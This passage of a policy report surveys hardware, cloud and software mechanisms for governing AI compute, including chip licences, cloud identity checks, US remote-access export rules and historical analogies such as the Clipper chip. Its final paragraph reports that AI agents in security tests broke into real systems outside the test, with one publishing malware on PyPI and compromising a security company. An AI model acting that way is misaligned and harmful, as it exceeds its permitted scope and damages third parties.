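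Engineers could build a cruder version sooner by replacing a server's network card, which carries most of the data sent to other servers. Even sooner, developers could run their training software in a trusted execution environment and show auditors a signed record. This would confirm which software ran but would not stop the owner from running something else. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's trusted execution environment did not yet work across several servers, and large training runs need several.

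### Caps on the links between chips

A government might want to let a buyer run AI models but not train large ones. Running one copy of a model takes a few dozen chips and training a large one takes thousands, so the government could limit how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to set such a limit.

In the "fixed set" version, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, with fast links between them but only slow links to anything outside. In the "adjustable cap" version, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. It connects only to authorised chips, up to a maximum number that a regulator can change with a signed instruction. In both versions, a chip would stop working if it detected altered firmware or an unauthorised connection.

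The outside links would have to be very slow. One proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comments, would limit them to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Two pods training a model with a trillion weights might have to exchange two bytes of data per weight, or two terabytes. Sending that through a single 1-gigabyte-per-second link would take over half an hour, compared with a few seconds over the fast links that H100s use among themselves. But if each of 64 chips in a pod had its own link of that speed, the exchange would take about half a minute. So a regulator would have to limit the pod's total bandwidth rather than each chip's, and training methods that exchange data less often would make even that limit less effective.

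Link caps are also easier to defeat than licences. An attacker who wants to use 10,000 chips without licences has to unlock all of them, but joining separate pods into one cluster may require altering only a few devices to act as bridges. Fixed pods also pose a practical problem, because chips in large clusters often break and the owner needs some way to replace them.

Ansari rates link caps inside the chip as speculative, but thinks limits in the surrounding network equipment could come sooner. Some of the necessary hardware may be developed even without regulation, because AI companies have reason to want encryption on the links between chips to protect their models from theft. The H100 can already encrypt data going to a server's main processor. If the links between chips were also encrypted, a regulator could restrict which chips received the keys to read one another's data.

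### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, including many that don't involve changing the chip, and rated each on a four-level scale of readiness. The table gives examples and separates those that Ansari considers most useful for an international treaty:

| Readiness | Most useful for a treaty | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, power monitoring | Cloud providers' billing records, export controls |
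| Near-term | Chip registries | Identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Metering on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches | Trusted execution for large training runs |
| Speculative | Shared cryptographic control of training runs | Link caps inside the chip |

To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector would pick two copies, repeat the training steps between them and check whether the result matched the later copy.

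Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. A government can demand records from companies on its own territory and punish those that lie. Rival governments can't do that to each other, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on trust. But physical inspection and power monitoring, which would both be central to a treaty, are ready now. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement of published work, which may lag behind what chip companies or intelligence agencies have built in secret.

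CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions. As Ansari reports, CNAS allows another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If companies started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware changes of this kind would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier.

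If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, chips made before the change would make up at most an eighth of it after three years, but they could still do as much work as they do today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes caps and licences on chips as part of a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, and acknowledges that the hardware isn't ready.

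Less secure versions of these limits could be useful earlier against weaker opponents. A company trying to avoid reporting rules will probably attack the software, and existing protections make that harder. A well-funded criminal group might also disturb the chip's power supply or measure its power use. A government could open and rewire some chips but not thousands of them, so Ansari worries more that it would add a bypass at the factory. CNAS therefore proposes starting with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, then adding tamper-evident hardware and inspections, and only later relying on tamper-resistant chips that don't need inspections.

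### The dispute over kill switches

The political argument over chips with built-in limits began before anyone had built one. In mid-2025, after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency also demanded documents. The US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act at the time, so Chinese officials had some reason to wonder what future American chips might contain.

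Nvidia replied in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement aimed as much at American politicians as at China. The company denied that its chips had any of the three and argued that they never should. Nvidia said a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", who could use it to disable hospital scanners or air-traffic systems. It compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

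Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993. The chip let the government obtain the keys to users' communications. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and Nvidia argues that the backdoor itself undermined confidence in the product. Nvidia would lose sales if buyers distrusted its chips, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. Anyone who stole the private key for signing licences could unlock every chip that relied on it, and destroying every copy of the key could permanently disable those chips.

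CNAS had already answered part of this objection, arguing that chips need neither secret monitoring nor an insecure backdoor. Users could prove what they were doing without revealing sensitive data, and the licences would work much like the keys that unlock paid software. CNAS would also put these limits mainly on data-centre AI chips, which would leave out much of the equipment on Nvidia's list. Petrie proposes using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not expose them all, and keeping several backup copies in different places. These measures would limit the damage from an attack, but a government would still be creating a new target.

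The political objection is harder to answer. A country that buys chips under licence depends on whoever renews the licence. If that is the US government, a trade dispute could lead to the buyer's data centres being shut down. Ansari points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no power to switch off a member's reactors.

One reply is to share the keys among several governments. Suppose five governments hold one key each and a licence needs three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys, and the chips would stop only if three governments refused to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft much harder, but any one government could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

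Another option is to publish the designs so that each country's experts can look for hidden switches. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this for the guarantee processor, which is much simpler than an AI chip and contains fewer trade secrets. But a published design reassures buyers only if they can check that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to check this and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing scans of randomly chosen chips with the design. They also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that two of them agree on.

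Governments could also do without the off-switch. A FlexHEG chip in a case that shows signs of tampering could report on its work, but nobody could use it to shut down a data centre. That would remove most of the political objection and much of the security risk. But if a report showed that an owner had broken the rules, governments would have to stop the owner by other means.

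## Identity checks, monitoring and licences for cloud computing

Cloud providers control the machines they rent out and can end a customer's access whenever the contract or the law allows it. Engineers are trying to build a similar off-switch into chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a government that can give orders to cloud providers can cut off computing power to two of the leading AI developers without waiting for new hardware. But a provider can act only against a customer it has identified, and it needs some idea of what that customer is doing.

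In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare the role of cloud providers in AI regulation to that of airlines and banks. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and banks keep records and help stop money laundering. Cloud providers have some similar duties, such as reporting child sexual abuse material.

### What a provider can see

A customer who rents chips gets a set of servers and runs its own software on them. Providers promise not to look at the software or data without permission, except where the law compels them or they need to keep the cluster working. Running a data centre nevertheless produces a lot of other information. Heim and colleagues interviewed people at six cloud companies and read several providers' privacy policies to find out what they keep:

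| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
| Single server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
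| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most useful of these for a regulator, because the provider's income depends on their accuracy. They also put an upper limit on the size of any training run:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, known as 40% utilisation, they perform about 10^24 operations in total, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Even at 100% utilisation, they could not have exceeded 2.6 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit arithmetic, whatever the customer was running.

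The provider can refine this estimate with measurements from the data centre. The network layout shows which servers had fast enough links to train one model together. Power use shows when the chips were busy, but it isn't proportional to the amount of arithmetic they did. Ansari adds that a provider can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

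A provider also has to watch how fast a customer uses compute. Someone could train a model for a month with one provider, then move the half-trained model to another, and stay below a limit on total operations at both. Heim and colleagues point out that each provider could still notice the customer renting enough chips at once for a very large run.

### Recognising a training run

Billing records show how much computing a customer could have done, but not whether the customer was training a model or answering users' questions. A frontier training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant level, exchange data with one another in regular patterns, and send little to the internet.

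Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and classifiers trained on this data distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers have done about as well on general scientific computing, some using only power measurements.

These results come from tests in which nobody was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues note that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. Ansari found no systematic test of how well classifiers perform when customers disguise their work.

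A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud provider handles 10,000 jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 500 of the others, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. If the provider first set aside every job too small to be a frontier training run and had 50 left, including the ten real runs, it would wrongly flag only about two, and about four in five flags would be correct.

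Heim and colleagues therefore start with size. Under their procedure, the provider would:

1. List the combinations of chips and networks that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost.
2. Run known jobs on these combinations and record the measurements, perhaps sharing them with other providers.
3. Use the records to set thresholds or train a classifier.
4. Verify the identity of any customer who wants one of the listed combinations, and ask what it is for.
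5. Compare the customer's answer with the classifier's result, and investigate when they disagree or the result is unclear.

A customer could still disguise training by adding pointless internet traffic or varying how hard the chips work. That would slow the training, and even a small slowdown is expensive on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A state-backed developer might pay the extra cost anyway. Heim and colleagues expect disguised training to become more common as frontier models become more valuable, much as criminals split bank deposits into small sums to avoid automatic reports.

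Cloud providers cannot check some things without access to the customer's code or data, such as whether the customer ran a required safety test. A trusted execution environment might let the customer prove this without revealing anything else, but the method is not yet established in commercial use.

### The know-your-customer proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies verify who is renting advanced AI chips from them, much as banks have long had to verify their customers. American cloud companies had no duty to do this at the time. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI.

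Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers who use large amounts of compute. The government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it regularly, and providers would work out each customer's total from the chip-hours they bill. A customer would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations after about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The provider could set a warning at half that amount, which a customer using 20,000 H100s would trigger after about ten weeks.

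Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity, keep records, and tell the government about anyone who matched an official description of a high-risk customer. The government could order the provider to refuse service. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a stricter check from banking, in which the provider might commission an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the company. Egan and Heim also want providers to check that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account, so that an AI system acting on its own could not rent chips to copy itself.

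Egan and Heim saw the scheme partly as an alternative to a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, which a July 2023 bill proposed. A provider that rents out a chip keeps it in its own building, knows how many hours the customer uses, and can cut off access at any time, whereas selling the chip to a Chinese company permanently gives up American control of it. Egan and Heim feared that a ban would make American cloud companies lose customers and push Chinese developers to build their own capacity.

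Renting chips to a company gives a government more control over future training than selling them does, but only if someone uses the power to cut the company off. Renting gives no more control over models the company has already finished. If officials let a company rent chips for a year and then end its access, it keeps every model it has trained, provided it has downloaded the weights.

### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule

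President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in late October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs and computing clusters. It also directed the department to require American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models.

A cluster counted as large if it could perform 10^20 operations per second and its machines had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. In H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic, that is

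$$\frac{10^{20}}{9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 101{,}000$$

The order did not say which number format to use. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so about 50,000 would have been enough to reach the threshold if 8-bit operations counted. No company was publicly known to have a cluster of 100,000 H100s in October 2023, though xAI had one about a year later.

The order's threshold for reporting a model was 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using the chip's full 16-bit speed, the number is closer to 38,000. By the 16-bit count, a developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to require reporting.

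The cloud duties needed a detailed regulation, which the department proposed in January 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required every American provider of rented computing infrastructure to keep a written programme for identifying its customers, and to make its foreign resellers do the same. The provider would proceed roughly as follows:

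1. Find out whether the customer and all its "beneficial owners" are American. If they are, the rule makes no further demands.
2. If not, record the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, as well as the internet addresses it uses and the time of each access.
3. Verify the identity with documents or by other means before opening the account.
4. Refuse, limit or close the account if doubts remain.
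5. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25% of it. If five foreign investors each owned 20%, none would meet the ownership test, so the provider would have to work out whether any of them had substantial control, which is much harder than reading a list of shareholders.

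The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's because it included free trials and had no minimum amount of compute, so it could cover a Spanish shop renting a web server. But it was narrower in that it excluded American customers, who can also build dangerous models. Heim and colleagues wanted checks on any customer, domestic or foreign, that used enough compute for frontier AI.

The rule also had a section on reporting foreign customers' AI training. That section applied to large models that could assist in cyberattacks, and the department was to define these models in technical terms later.

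President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the proposed rule was still not final that March. The identity checks were also based on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, so the revocation did not by itself prevent the department from adopting them. Ansari argues that Executive Order 14110 proved reporting by cloud providers workable, but this seems too generous because the rule that would have required them to report foreign customers' training runs was never in force while the order lasted.

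### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The October 2022 chip controls stopped Chinese companies from buying an H100 without a licence, but not from renting one in Malaysia or even the United States. US export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge, and renting a chip remotely does not move it.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this position to three opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2009, the bureau decided that a company providing computing capacity was not the exporter of whatever a customer made with it. In 2011, it added that the provider needed no export licence for foreign technicians who might have access to customers' controlled data. In 2014, it decided that letting people abroad use software online was not an export if they could not download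 it. All three opinions concerned particular cases, and the bureau wrote them years before AI chips were restricted.

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than they had obtained from any other single source. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a lower figure of 670,000, which would still raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

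### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close the gap by changing the export-control statute. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the Bureau of Industry and Security may regulate, alongside exports and transfers. It would not itself prohibit any rental, and the bureau would still have to decide which items and customers need a licence and how readily to grant one. The House text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers use over a network by any "foreign person" if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It extends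 to negligent access, but to establish a crime, prosecutors would still have to prove as much about a defendant's state of mind as they do now.

During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said the bill was limited to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The House text has no such limit, but his description fits the Senate version, which Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in December 2025. That version was still in committee in March 2026.

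The two texts also differ in which services they cover. Cloud companies sell three broad kinds:

- Infrastructure, where the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them.
- Platforms, where the customer brings data or a model and the provider supplies ready-made tools to train or run it.
- Finished software, such as a chatbot.

The Senate bill covers only infrastructure. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could still train its model on the same chips through a managed platform. It wants the Senate to add platforms, including any service that lets a customer train, adjust or run an AI model.

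The House definition is broad enough to also cover finished software, so the bureau could decide who abroad may use an American AI model. IAPS is open to giving the bureau that power but wants Congress to set clear limits. Officials have already tried to restrict models under other rules. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary used rules written for military and intelligence customers to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to foreign nationals. It was unclear whether those rules covered use over the internet.

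### The limit of 12 million TPP

The executive branch acted before Congress had finished. The rule of November 2026 added a section numbered 744.24 to the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export control. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

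Section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies that are based in, or have an ultimate owner in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. It does not treat renting compute as exporting. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the bureau has greatly narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not fully abandoned it.

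"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

These would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. With Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP each, a data centre would reach the limit at 333.

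The limit rules out frontier training at one site, but a Chinese developer can still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 below it. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips to train V3, which 760 H100s could supply in five months.

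The compute can also be spread over several "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with 500 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and 500 in Singapore would be over the limit if it ran the two sites as one system. The firm advises companies to comment on how compute should be added up across sites.

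Several other features make the section hard to avoid. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it receives its chips needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The licence requirement also applies to chips inside foreign-made servers. Officials will review applications case by case, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

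Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, which needs new chips every year, but a weak one to an operator that plans to use its current chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals could be challenged.

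Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, are exempt. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives online shops and social media companies as examples. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business but makes the provider's job harder, because a Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some to train a language model. The provider would have to tell the two uses apart from outside, and the 95% result does not show that it could.

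The rule also appears to leave out some data centres in the United States. It applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, and an American provider that buys chips for a data centre in Texas does neither. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rentals from that data centre more clearly, because its definition depends on where the user is and not on how the data centre got its chips. It would also give the bureau a stronger case if a foreign cloud company argued in court that a change of customer isn't a transfer.

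### Splitting, ownership and privacy

A customer can divide its work among providers. Ten unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. If one customer used all 7,000 to train a single model, it would arguably be linking the data centres itself, but the individual providers might not know. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about large customers, and ask the government for guidance on doing so without breaking competition law.

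Splitting work between data centres would help a single developer avoid the limit more than it would help China as a whole. To keep renting a million H100-equivalents below the limit, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres. Slow connections between providers would also make it harder to train one large model across them. So even if many customers split their work, the rule could still reduce the total computing power that Chinese companies rent, provided that data centres identify their customers correctly. A Chinese company that rents through a front company in a third country can avoid the limit without splitting its work.

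Cloud rules also miss companies that own their chips. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and SpaceX does the same at its Colossus sites. Egan and Heim, like Heim and colleagues, think these companies should keep the same records as a cloud provider. But a company that reports on itself has a reason to report favourably, and the regulator can't check its report against a second company's records, which is the main advantage of regulating through the cloud. Smaller developers can also avoid cloud rules by buying their own chips. A criminal group that only wants to run stolen weights needs a few dozen chips and can keep them in a rented warehouse.

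Reporting customers' compute use to a government can reduce their privacy. Egan and Heim argue that it doesn't, because providers already have the figures for billing. But customers give a company these details to pay for a service, and sending them to a government is a different use. Even a count of chip-hours can show that a start-up has begun training a big model. The 2024 proposal would also have created a log of when and from where every foreign customer connected, including journalists and political dissidents with no interest in AI.

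A high threshold removes most of this problem, because the few companies that can rent tens of thousands of chips have much less claim to anonymity than a person with a small web server. But the threshold can't be very high if the purpose is to limit Chinese companies' use, as the figure of 760 H100s shows. Heim and colleagues warn that more detailed monitoring, with measurements from individual servers, could reveal something about the customer's data. This is a difficulty because several big providers sell AI models that compete with their customers' own.

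### How the EU, the UK and China supervise providers

European law treats cloud companies mainly as infrastructure that must not fail. A 2022 directive known as NIS2 requires them to manage security risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. Because banks depend on cloud services, financial supervisors also placed 19 technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, under direct oversight in November 2025.

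The EU collects yearly energy figures from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to power about 390 H100 chips in standard servers. These reports can help officials find large sites, but they don't identify customers or training runs. Under the AI Act, the developer has to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. The cloud provider has no matching duty, so the Commission can't routinely check the developer's figure against the provider's billing records.

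British cloud providers must register with the Information Commissioner's Office and report serious security incidents. The government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024, and a bill introduced in November 2025 extends security duties to data centres of one megawatt or more. That threshold is close to the American limit of 760 H100s, but the British rule is meant to keep sites secure and running, regardless of who rents them. For AI models, Britain relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. Ansari concludes that the EU, the UK and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

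China already checks identities more thoroughly than any of them. Since 2017 its cybersecurity law has required network operators to verify users' real identities for many services and to keep network logs for at least six months. Cloud companies need a telecommunications licence, and Amazon and Microsoft offer their cloud services in China through local partners that hold one. The government built this system to control online content and protect networks, not to count training compute. If it decided to count compute, it would find it easier to start than Western governments would, because the customer records already exist and the providers are used to handing them over.

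### Who has a cloud to regulate

A government can regulate a cloud provider that has data centres or its headquarters in the country. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, as are the headquarters of the three largest cloud companies. The US government can also use its chip controls to set conditions for foreign-owned data centres in other countries.

Researchers at Oxford University surveyed the major cloud companies and found AI data centres in only about 30 countries. American and Chinese companies ran the great majority of these centres. Some of the host countries had only older chips, which suit running models better than training them. Their governments may be able to monitor how people use AI locally, but not frontier training, which takes place elsewhere.

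Malaysia has large data centres and can make their operators identify customers, but a strict rule might send those customers to a neighbour. For this reason, Heim and colleagues think their scheme can last only if many countries adopt it. A host country that supervises too little also risks the United States withholding the next shipment of chips.

A country without data centres can't order anyone to cut off a training run, and its own developers rent machines under another government's rules. It can still tell a bank how to test a credit-scoring model, or fine a company that sells an unsafe medical system to its hospitals, because these rules apply to people and companies within its borders, wherever the chips are.

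## Design rules for software

Chips and data centres need software to run, so a government could also regulate how that software works. A design rule, which lawyers call an architecture mandate, requires or forbids a particular function in a program, whatever the user wants. In 1999 the law professor Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea behind such rules, which is that the design of software limits what people can do much as a law does. For AI, a government might require training software to record every large run, or forbid AI systems from posing as people online.

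### Who can remove a check

A design rule only works if the people it is meant to restrain can't easily change the software. Manufacturers sign a chip's firmware, and the chip rejects altered versions. Nvidia distributes most of its CUDA platform as compiled code, which takes outsiders a lot of work to alter, and they may have to repeat that work for each new version. In 2022 it published the source code for part of its Linux driver, but that part still has to load firmware that Nvidia has signed.

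The free library PyTorch offers no such protection. Suppose a law required it to stop any training run at 10^26 operations unless a regulator had approved the run. A developer could delete the check, rebuild the library and share the result, all of which PyTorch's licence allows. Many computers would also still have old versions without the check. The check would have trouble measuring the whole run, as a meter on a single chip would, because it would rely on the developer's own scripts to report the total.

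The government could make it illegal to remove the check. A large company would probably obey, but it would probably also obey a simpler law requiring it to report its large training runs. For such companies, the rule on PyTorch adds little to a reporting law.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip of 1993, which Nvidia cites as a warning against kill switches, encrypted telephone calls but let the police decrypt them. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two halves and gave each half to a different agency. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators could use the serial number to request the two halves, rebuild the chip's key and decrypt the call.

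The receiving chip refused to work unless this block looked valid, but it tested the block with a checksum of only 16 bits. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's test device, so the average time needed was

$$2^{16} \times 0.038 \text{ seconds} \approx 42 \text{ minutes}$$

The two callers could then talk securely, and the block would be useless to the police.

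Engineers could have fixed this flaw with a longer checksum. The government's bigger problem was that the standard was voluntary, so nobody had to buy the chip. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held, and anyone could download PGP, a free encryption program with no key for the government. AT&T sold a telephone with the chip, mostly to the government itself, and the project was effectively over by 1996.

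### Wiretaps in telephone networks

Congress had more success with telephone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires them to build networks that can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to investigators with a court order. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. The law specifies what the networks must be able to do, but it doesn't let the police dictate their design. In 2005 regulators extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

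The law is still in force after more than thirty years, but wiretapping functions attract spies. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the interception software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The American law did not apply in Greece, but Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had built similar functions into them. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telephone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

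The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the 1994 law also required carriers to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November. Carriers clearly have to provide the interception function, but whether they have to protect it is much less clear.

### Banknotes in image editors

Adobe Photoshop has blocked users from opening good scans of many banknotes since 2003. A group of central banks developed the detection software and gave it to software companies, and Adobe included it voluntarily. Many colour photocopiers have a separate check for a pattern of five small rings printed on notes from many countries.

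These checks discourage people who would otherwise print a few notes on an office copier, but they don't stop a skilled counterfeiter. The free image editor GIMP has no banknote detector, and users soon found ways around the one in Photoshop. Almost nobody except counterfeiters notices the checks, so companies have had little reason to remove them.

### Encryption exports and code as speech

For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market encryption only if it used short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, tried enough of them to break the encryption in an exported version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. Foreign programmers could write stronger software themselves, so the rule weakened American products without keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted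 it. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Under the rules, the State Department let people export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. PGP's supporters printed its source code, mailed the books to Europe and scanned the pages there.

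Two academics challenged the rules under the free speech protections of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing system unlawfully restrained his speech. That opinion never became binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court issued a narrower ruling in favor of Peter Junger, a law professor. It held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government may have stronger grounds to regulate code because it also makes computers do things. In 2001 a third court applied similar reasoning to a program that unlocked DVDs, and upheld an order against posting it.

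These cases suggest that an American law requiring a licence to publish a training library would be hard to defend in court. Requiring a company to include a log in a commercial product would be easier to defend, but it raises the separate question of whether the government can make a company write code. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses the closest American case. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it get into a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected, partly on free-speech grounds. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so no court settled the matter. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist compulsory monitoring firmware on AI chips for similar reasons, although they note that the big AI developers have been fairly willing to work with the government.

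### Why some of these rules lasted

The wiretap law has lasted because it applies to companies that need a network to do business. Customers can't remove the wiretap function from the telephone exchange, and rival carriers have to include it too. No law requires banknote detection, but it costs companies almost nothing and very rarely annoys honest customers. The Clipper chip and the export limits made products worse for their buyers, who could get better ones elsewhere.

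Both lasting measures also remain useful despite a good deal of evasion. Criminals can use encrypted messaging apps that the wiretap law does not cover, and counterfeiters can use GIMP, but the police still catch some of the criminals and central banks see fewer amateur forgeries. An AI rule meant to reduce common misuse of commercial products could work the same way. Such a rule would be much less suitable for preventing every dangerous training run, because the developer most determined to carry one out would also be the most likely to remove the check.

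### Attacks through software components

Most software is built from other people's software. A Python programmer who installs one package from PyPI, the language's main public repository, may automatically get dozens more. A malicious package can do almost anything the programmer's account can do. In December 2022, someone uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as a component of PyTorch. For about five days, people who installed a test version of PyTorch could get the fake one, which stole passwords and access keys.

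In 2026 AI agents carried out attacks of this kind themselves. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it can use for many steps without a person's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which its Claude models broke into real systems outside the test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published malware on PyPI and compromised a security company.

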